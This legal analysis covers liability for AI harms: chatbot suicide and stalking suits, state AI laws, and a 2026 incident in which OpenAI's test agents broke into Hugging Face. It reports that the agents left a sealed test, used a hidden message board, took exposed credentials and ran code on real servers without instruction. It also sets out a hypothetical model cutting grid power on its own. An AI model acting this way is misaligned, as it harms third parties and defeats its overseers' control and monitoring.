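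| He broke the terms of use, which required a parent's consent and banned self-harm and evading safeguards | Minors can cancel most contracts in California, and the ban shows that OpenAI foresaw such use |
| He had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT | A defendant must take an injured person as it finds him |

The second defence is the strongest on breach, because a jury could find that a company whose product gave so many warnings had taken reasonable care. But OpenAI weakened this defence on the day the Raines sued, when it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training wore off. The Raines can quote that statement because it is OpenAI's own, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew of the problem before Adam died.

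In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy put *Raine* and 11 other cases under common management in San Francisco, so that one judge could prepare them for trial. He paused all 12 until that judge was appointed. OpenAI had supported the plan and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion discussed eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes four new private suits that, in mid-October, the lawyers expected to join the group. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

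In March 2026, a jury accepted a similar argument about social media. In the first of a series of test trials, it found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive and had substantially contributed to the plaintiff's mental health problems, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). The chatbot plaintiffs can cite this verdict to argue that juries can judge the psychological effects of a design. But the jury in that case did not have to decide why a person took his own life.

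### Would he have died anyway?

The Raines must first prove factual cause. In California, this means showing that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. The conduct ordinarily does not meet that test if he would have died without it.

Chat logs are unusually good evidence for some of what plaintiffs must prove, because in most suits over a suicide the family has to reconstruct private conversations from memory. The logs record what the person wrote and when, and what the chatbot answered. They can show whether he disclosed a plan, whether the chatbot supplied information he then used, and how quickly he acted after its last message.

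A chat log cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot. They might have confided in a friend, or confided in nobody and died sooner. The log also leaves out the user's school, family and medical treatment, so a jury that reads thousands of pages of chat may give the chatbot too much weight. Sewell's journal helps Garcia's case because it shows how the chatbot fit into the rest of his life.

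Coincidence also makes causation harder to prove. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite OpenAI's figure of 67.7 million weekly users in the United States, where about 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If the users resembled the whole population, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some would have told it how they felt. A list of deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT is therefore weak proof of general causation. Those deaths could occur even if ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it caused, though OpenAI could still be liable for the ones it caused.

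The plaintiffs can narrow the comparison by blaming a particular feature. An expert could replay the logged conversation on a less sycophantic version of the model, or on one that ended the discussion and offered a crisis line, and show that the answers would have changed. The expert could not test how the boy would have reacted to those answers, so the family would also need a psychiatrist's opinion and evidence from his own behaviour, for instance that he had put off a plan when someone had talked to him kindly.

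In her claim over the lack of a warning, Garcia alleged that she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known its dangers. A jury can judge a mother's testimony about what she would have done more easily than it can judge what Sewell would have done after a different conversation.

### Suicide as an intervening act

A plaintiff who proves factual cause still has to prove proximate cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free and deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They have made exceptions, but each applies only partly to chatbots.

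Hospitals and jails must take reasonable steps to prevent suicides by the people they hold. In 1988 the California Supreme Court refused to extend such a duty to church pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man without referring him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that it has no more duty to prevent a user's suicide than the pastors had to prevent the young man's. The plaintiffs would answer that the pastors merely failed to prevent a suicide, whereas ChatGPT allegedly encouraged one.

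Under a 1960 California ruling, a careless defendant can be liable if it caused a mental illness that left the victim unable to resist the impulse to kill himself. This exception may fit cases where a chatbot drove a user into delusions better than cases where the user was already suicidal. A long and apparently rational conversation about suicide could even weaken the family's case, because it might suggest that the user could still control himself.

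Under the same ruling, the plaintiff need not prove an irresistible impulse if the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The Raines' claim that OpenAI knowingly weakened its safeguards moves their case closer to this exception. However, accepting a risk in order to keep users is not the same as intending to distress them.

Courts can also apply the usual test of proximate cause, which limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. Leaving a chatbot without adequate protections for suicidal users is careless because one of them may die by suicide. On this reasoning, the victim's suicide cannot excuse the company, because the protections were meant to prevent it. This is the plaintiffs' best argument, and OpenAI's 377 flags would support it.

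In four of the eight cases, the plaintiffs also rely on negligence per se, which lets them use the breach of a safety statute to help prove carelessness. They cite a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The word "deliberately" is an obstacle because a model is not a person who can commit a crime, and its developer normally doesn't know about the conversation while it is happening.

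California juries can divide fault by percentage, as one did between the driver and the grocery company in *Cabral*. A family could therefore recover part of its loss by proving that ChatGPT was one of several causes.

State governments can avoid much of this problem by suing over what OpenAI told the public. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised harmful products as safe. Under most consumer protection laws, a state can win penalties for a false claim without proving that it led to a particular death.

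### Jane Doe and the restored account

Chatbot conversations can also harm people other than the user. In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint filed by Edelson PC in April 2026, a San Francisco woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. He was a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. She says that the chatbot told him powerful people were watching him, and that when she urged him to see a professional, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity".

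The chatbot also wrote dozens of reports about her that resembled clinical assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her 26 percent. He sent material like this to her family, friends and colleagues. Death threats followed, and in January 2026 the police arrested him on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and later ordered his release because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time.

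OpenAI had received several warnings, according to Doe:

| Date in 2025 | Warning | What it revealed about Doe |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it | Nothing, as far as Doe can yet show |
| About 31 August | He emailed OpenAI's safety team a link to one of the reports | Her full name and his fixation on her |
| 13 November | Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and asked for a ban | The victim, the user and the kind of harm |

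OpenAI rejected his appeal on the day of the ban but restored the account the next day, saying it had made a mistake. It called Doe's report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never contacted her again. After she sued, it announced it had suspended the relevant accounts.

Robert Tauler, a lawyer outside the case, told the Daily Journal that "the causation is very attenuated". Another outside lawyer, Nathan Mubasher, thought the decision to restore the account would be much harder to defend than the chatbot's behaviour, because a human made it "with full information".

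The complaint leaves some doubt about how much the reviewer knew. Doe alleges that the reviewer saw an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But she knows of the title from a screenshot that the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after the review. Elsewhere she treats the title as proof that he became more dangerous once the account was restored. If the conversation began in September, the reviewer could not have seen it in August. Doe does not have his chat logs, so she will need the court to order OpenAI to produce them.

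Timing also affects causation. Her own letter was the clearest warning, but the worst threats after it came by voicemail and text message, which he could have sent without ChatGPT. The reports depended much more on the chatbot, because she says he could not have produced so many without it, but many of them predate her letter. Her best claim may therefore concern the reports he generated between the end of August, when OpenAI restored his account, and his arrest.

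Doe's first legal claim, negligent entrustment, fits that theory. It means giving a dangerous thing to someone you should know is unfit to have it, such as car keys to a drunk person. She also wants an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the injunction would stop ChatGPT from providing therapy or writing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people, and would require safeguards against reinforcing delusions. A judge could base such an order on an injury that has already happened and a known person who may repeat it, neither of which Wagner had.

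### Must OpenAI protect a stranger?

The leading case on a duty to protect strangers came from a murder at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

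The duty came from the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with its hundreds of millions of users, whom it does not examine or treat. Doe can reply that people tell ChatGPT what they would tell a therapist, and that OpenAI can cut off a dangerous user's access at once, while a therapist cannot take away a patient's weapons. Under California law, a defendant that helped to create the danger may also owe a duty without any special relationship, and Doe alleges that the chatbot made the man more dangerous.

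An internal flag helps establish a duty of care because a company that has built a detector for a kind of danger can hardly argue that such danger was unforeseeable. Whether the company breached that duty depends on how reliable the flag was and what the staff did with it.

OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a million of them is planning serious violence, that is 700 people. Software that catches all 700 but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would also flag about 700,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. A duty to warn someone after every flag would overwhelm the police with false alarms and expose many private conversations. The *Tarasoff* judges thought unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for saving lives, but they were considering a therapist who had met the patient.

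This argument is good against liability for an unread flag but much weaker once a person has examined the account. OpenAI could review the account, keep it closed while in doubt, or answer a named victim's letter with little effort and without revealing anything to outsiders. A court could require those steps without requiring the company to warn strangers. The flag alone would be poor proof that OpenAI could foresee stalking, because it concerned a mass-casualty weapon rather than an obsession with a former girlfriend, but Doe's letter supplies the missing evidence.

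### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. OpenAI wants the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has answered that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

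Her claim is harder than Doe's if it depends on a duty to warn. Doe gave OpenAI her name, but a gunman who attacks a campus may not know in advance whom he will shoot. In 1980 the California Supreme Court ruled that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood when it released a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there. He then killed a child in the neighbourhood. Florida law is even less favourable to such claims, because one of the state's appeal courts declined to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991.

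The widow has a better argument if she says that OpenAI should have made ChatGPT refuse to help. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* supports this argument, though it does not bind other judges, because the Florida duty Conway applied covers a general risk to others and does not require an identifiable victim. The widow would then have to show that the chatbot gave the gunman something that mattered to the attack. If he could have found the same facts through a web search, OpenAI would argue that a refusal would have changed nothing. She would have to answer from the logs, for instance if they show that he described his intentions and the chatbot encouraged him or helped him plan the attack.

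## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In the chatbot suits, a person committed the final harmful act, against himself or someone else. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The break-in injured no one, but it is a clear case of AI agents causing harm without instructions, and both companies have described it in detail.

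### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets in an environment without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full hacking ability. The agents that carried out most of the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

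Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents set up a hidden message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. On 8 July they got onto the internet, and some of them inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They found users' login credentials exposed online, used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, and on 11 July began running their own commands on its servers.

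Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They had read that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer, but OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data, including a file from one user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models or datasets.

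According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and publicly admitted its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

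OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were misusing OpenAI's internal systems, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI later asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes both warnings. A plaintiff would need a court order to learn who at OpenAI knew what in June.

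### Other companies' agents

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation, according to Martin (2026) in *The AI Law Professor*. In one, the practice target had the same name as a real website, and the model took several hundred rows of live data from that website. The organisations learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic called them. Meta disclosed a similar case and blamed an outside testing company for mistakenly giving its model internet access. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems.

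Martin thinks the models followed their instructions. They had been told they had no internet access, so they treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. However, Anthropic's later review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covered a fourth case, judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A plaintiff could use either explanation. The first suggests that the test was carelessly prepared and the second that the model was faulty, and the developer is responsible for its models and usually for its tests.

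OpenAI's agents had less excuse. One wrote in its reasoning that they were attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part.

### Whose intent counts?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year through such an intrusion can also sue. Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists, so it would have had little trouble proving that loss. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the statute requires neither malice nor a profit motive.

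It requires intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* cites several law firms' view that no court has yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program, rather than a human, causes the intrusion.

A plaintiff could cite the agents' written reasoning, which reads like a confession, as evidence of intent. But courts normally judge a company's intent by its employees' state of mind. The reasoning can also be interpreted more mildly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

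OpenAI's employees intended the agents to hack only the practice targets, and no public evidence shows that anyone at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July. The plaintiff could allege wilful blindness, which means believing a fact to be very likely and deliberately avoiding confirming it. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is some evidence of that. But the staff who made it knew about misbehaviour inside OpenAI's own network, which is not the same as knowing that the agents would attack another company. In early July, OpenAI also took the compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials before it resumed testing, which looks more like an inadequate repair than a deliberate attempt to avoid learning the facts.

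On 5 August 2026 a federal appeal court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a computer fraud claim over AI agents made by Perplexity. The ruling is of little help here because human users had sent those agents to act for them.

The statute also bars suits under it over negligent software design, so a company harmed by carelessness cannot win by calling it computer fraud. Federal prosecutors could bring a case without Hugging Face's consent, but they would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

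### No sale and no willing plaintiff

Product liability would avoid the question of intent, but it applies only to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. OpenAI had not distributed the research model to anybody. It does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers get, and OpenAI was using them itself. If a carmaker's prototype leaves the test track and hits a cyclist, the cyclist sues over the way the company ran the test. (A separate form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities and needs no sale.)

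Negligence fits the facts much better. OpenAI would argue that it had to disable safeguards to find out how dangerous its models were, and that it relied on a sealed environment to contain them. This is a good reason to stop the models from refusing to hack but not to leave out monitoring, because software that silently watches the agents does not lower their scores. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it ran on much of its other work were not running on these tests.

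The plaintiff would also have to show that the careless part of OpenAI's conduct caused the break-in. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some conditions when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. If leaving out those precautions multiplied the risk by 100, the probability of causation would be 99 percent under the formula that courts use for toxic chemicals. But those precautions are also among the ones that OpenAI had the best reason to leave out of a test of maximum ability.

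Carelessness is easier to prove in a claim over the missing monitors, but causation is harder. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company has improved its monitors with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue. OpenAI would be reluctant to tell a jury that its staff might have ignored another alert, because it would be excusing one careless act by pointing to another.

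Hugging Face might also have trouble recovering its losses, because California courts often refuse compensation for purely financial harm caused by carelessness. It would therefore want to argue that the agents damaged its property by taking over its servers.

No court is likely to decide any of this, because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he instead asked OpenAI for computing power to build defences. The two companies also work together. Independent Tribune lists other people who might sue after such a breach, including customers whose data the agents exposed and shareholders who lost money. Each would have to prove their own injury.

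### "The AI did it" is no defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff alleges.

AB 316 may change less than it appears to. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko said that excuses of this kind "do not currently exist in the eyes of the law", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. But Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). AB 316 settles part of that question in California.

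AB 316 doesn't make the rest of the plaintiff's case any easier. A developer can still argue that its conduct did not lead to the injury, or that others share the blame. The plaintiff must also still prove every element of the claim. If a statute punishes only a person who acts knowingly, the plaintiff has to show that someone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI can deny that anyone did, and a judge will have to decide whether that denial is also the forbidden defence, reworded.

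### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

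LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central allegation, that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them. The statute lets the owner of the computers sue, but LASST doesn't own them, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that is unlawful under another statute or is unfair.

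To use that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted such a claim from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The court said this work counts if it serves the group's existing mission and is separate from preparing the lawsuit. LASST exists to do legal work, so OpenAI is likely to ask how much of the diverted effort went into the suit itself. A federal court would probably have turned LASST away, since *Clapper* held that people cannot gain standing by spending money to guard against a feared harm.

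OpenAI can make a similar objection to LASST's use of AB 316, which concerns AI that harmed "the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, and LASST then chose to respond.

The word "knowingly" raises the same difficulty as intent does in the federal statute. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also argues that OpenAI's practice of letting others bear the harm of its unsafe decisions is unfair. That argument is more promising because it does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in at the time.

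LASST wants an injunction and no damages. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, and from knowingly using an unfair practice that threatens the public with serious harm. The first part might achieve little, because it repeats what the criminal law already forbids, and if another group of agents escaped without the staff's knowledge, OpenAI would say that it had not acted knowingly. An order requiring monitoring during every hacking test would be easier to enforce, because a judge could check whether OpenAI had complied.

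To get any injunction, LASST must also show that a break-in is likely to happen again. It cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May and on Australian government websites. OpenAI can point to changes it has made since July, including more isolated test environments and compulsory monitoring of its most capable models when they can use software tools in tests. An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident serious but the suit "completely without merit". In early October the case was still at its first stage, and no judge had ruled on any of these points.

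### What California and New York require

Both states have passed laws on frontier AI that describe events like this one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

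- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The agents at Hugging Face did the second and the third, though on a far smaller scale.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing such risks and to follow it. The plan must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

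KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

This is probably the right result, but less certain than KQED suggests. SB 53 also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on its own controls. The Attorney General could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI's systems when they forged administrator credentials. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software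 flaw is not deception. The Attorney General could also ask whether OpenAI had followed its published plan, however the incident is classified.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, so it did not apply to the break-in. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It covered conduct by a model with no meaningful human intervention that would, if a human committed it, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That includes many more crimes than California's law does. The bill also required developers to report some near misses, such as a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under that rule.

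Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, so the act may now have the same gap. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

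The state can enforce these statutes even if Hugging Face does not want to sue, but they mostly penalise developers for failing to plan or report. A developer that published a plan, followed it and reported on time would owe the state nothing under either law, even if its agents broke into another company.

### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act without a complaint from Hugging Face. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

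The FTC polices deceptive and unfair business practices. It does not need to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in if it can show that the company misled customers about its safeguards. To call a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, so it can act before any injury occurs. It would have difficulty connecting an internal hacking test to consumers. An inquiry does not establish that either company broke the law.

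### Can a developer still say that nobody could have known?

Developers accused of negligence will often argue that they could not have foreseen their system's behaviour. After July 2026, that argument will be very hard to defend when agents break into other organisations during tests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". A plaintiff could quote those words against OpenAI, or use them to show that another developer had been warned. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google would also support her case.

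Under the *Gilead* ruling, the date of the developer's decision will matter. The warning was public for tests that began after 21 July. For the July break-in, a plaintiff would rely on what OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June, and perhaps on earlier testimony. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about having worked there on models cheating their way through the infrastructure they use. SB 53 is also useful evidence, because California's legislators named autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as dangers in 2025. A developer subject to the law can hardly say that nobody had thought of them.

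A developer could still argue that the next injury will be of a different kind. If agents looking for test answers disable a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the developer may say that it foresaw stolen data but not a death. That argument is weak because intruders are known to disrupt the systems they enter. It becomes stronger the more the claimed harm differs from what happened in July. The agents escaped from a test, and OpenAI did not notice for eleven days. But Hugging Face shut them out once it found them, and OpenAI stopped the tests soon after its own alert. The incident is therefore good evidence that a developer can lose track of its agents, but much weaker evidence that people will one day be unable to stop them.

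## A hypothetical disaster that nobody could have predicted

Since the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer can hardly say that nobody expected an AI agent to attack another organisation's computers. It would have a better excuse if its model did something that no known test could have revealed. The law professors Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law could deal with such a case, and an invented example helps show where each is right.

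### The blackout

Suppose a Californian developer releases a model, and a power company uses it to plan maintenance through an account that can also send commands to substations. The model works as intended for seven months. Then one August night, without any instruction, it opens circuit breakers in a sequence that wrecks several large transformers. Much of California loses power for eleven days during a heatwave. The blackout kills 400 people, and the total loss is $100 billion. One of the dead is a man whose home ventilator ran out of battery, and his daughter sues the developer for negligence.

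The developer ran every published safety test before release. Independent experts examine the model after the disaster, find no sign of hacking, and agree that no test known at the time would have revealed the behaviour. California's AB 316 prevents the developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but the developer can still argue that it took reasonable care. It can also blame the power company for giving the model access to substations, and a jury could divide the fault between them.

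A judge might end the case early by finding that the developer owed the daughter's father no duty of care. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the power company owed him no duty, because his landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. The company had been grossly negligent, but the judges feared that liability to everyone in the city would be crushing. The developer would certainly cite *Strauss*, although California's courts don't have to follow it and the developer's model did far more than fail to deliver a service.

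### Must the developer foresee the exact failure?

Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, and the exact path to it matters much less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. Britain's House of Lords held that he could recover damages, because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. Similarly, the daughter does not have to explain why the model cut off the power. She can argue it was foreseeable that an agent with access to a power grid might do so, and that people might die without power.

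The developer can argue that even this general danger seemed too unlikely to worry about. Lord Reid, a British judge, dealt with that argument in two cases. In the first, *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground in Manchester struck a woman outside her house. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years. The club had foreseen that it might happen again, but the House of Lords held that the risk was small enough to ignore. Reid added that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan quotes this line against AI developers.

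Reid limited the rule fifteen years later in *Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, an Australian appeal to the Privy Council. A ship's crew had let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. Such oil is very hard to ignite on water, but it caught fire, apparently because of welding on a nearby wharf, and damaged two other ships. Reid held that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the cost of removing it. The crew had no reason to let the oil spill, since doing so was illegal and wasted the oil.

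The two cases suggest that the developer's position depends on what it would have had to give up to prevent the blackout. If a simple lock on substation commands would have been enough, leaving it out resembles letting the oil spill. If the developer would have had to withhold a useful model from everyone, its position is closer to the cricket club's. American judges need not follow Reid, but their usual test, set out below, also compares the risk with the burden of avoiding it.

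Abungu proposes that, at the duty stage, judges treat physical injury by autonomous agents through misalignment, malfunction or misuse as a foreseeable category of harm. Judges would keep existing law where it already favours plaintiffs, and leave detailed questions about the accident to the breach and proximate cause stages. The daughter would therefore get past the duty stage, but a jury could still find that the developer had been careful.

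Abungu's reason is that developers chose opaque designs. A developer could object that nobody knows how to build an equally capable transparent model, so it could only choose whether to release an opaque one. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a court can call that choice careless.

### How much care does a small risk require?

The standard American test is Judge Learned Hand's formula, which Posner applied to a collider. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been away for 21 hours, and if he had been on board he could have called for help in time. With *B* for the burden of a precaution, *P* for the probability of an accident and *L* for the loss, the barge's owner should have taken the precaution if:

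*B < P × L*

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. For these, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose the developer could have spent $40 million on a control system that blocked unapproved commands to industrial equipment. The table applies the formula to a loss of $100 billion.

| Reduction in the chance of a blackout | Expected loss avoided | Does the formula require the $40 million precaution? |
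|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | No |

The precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 2,500. A very large loss can therefore justify expensive care against an unlikely event. But nobody has measured the probability. If two experts, neither with much data, estimate it at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, they give the jury opposite answers.

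The developer can't treat the probability as zero just because its tests found nothing, since agents have already done harm that nobody asked for. The daughter also can't infer a high probability from the blackout, because a court judges care by what the developer could have known at the time. In practice, the jury may never see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, as Ramakrishnan notes, jurors simply consider how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted.

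### Can the release itself be careless?

Weil thinks negligence law will often fail here. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he writes that a plaintiff must identify some reasonable action that would have prevented her injury, and that under current law "simply not building or deploying" the system does not count. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he writes that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury.

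Weil's argument relies on a distinction between how carefully people do something and whether or how much they do it. Suppose a truck driver takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier, drives carefully, and still hits a pedestrian. The longer drive increased the risk, but few judges would let a jury decide whether the view justified the added risk. Weil argues that courts similarly would not review the decision to release a frontier model.

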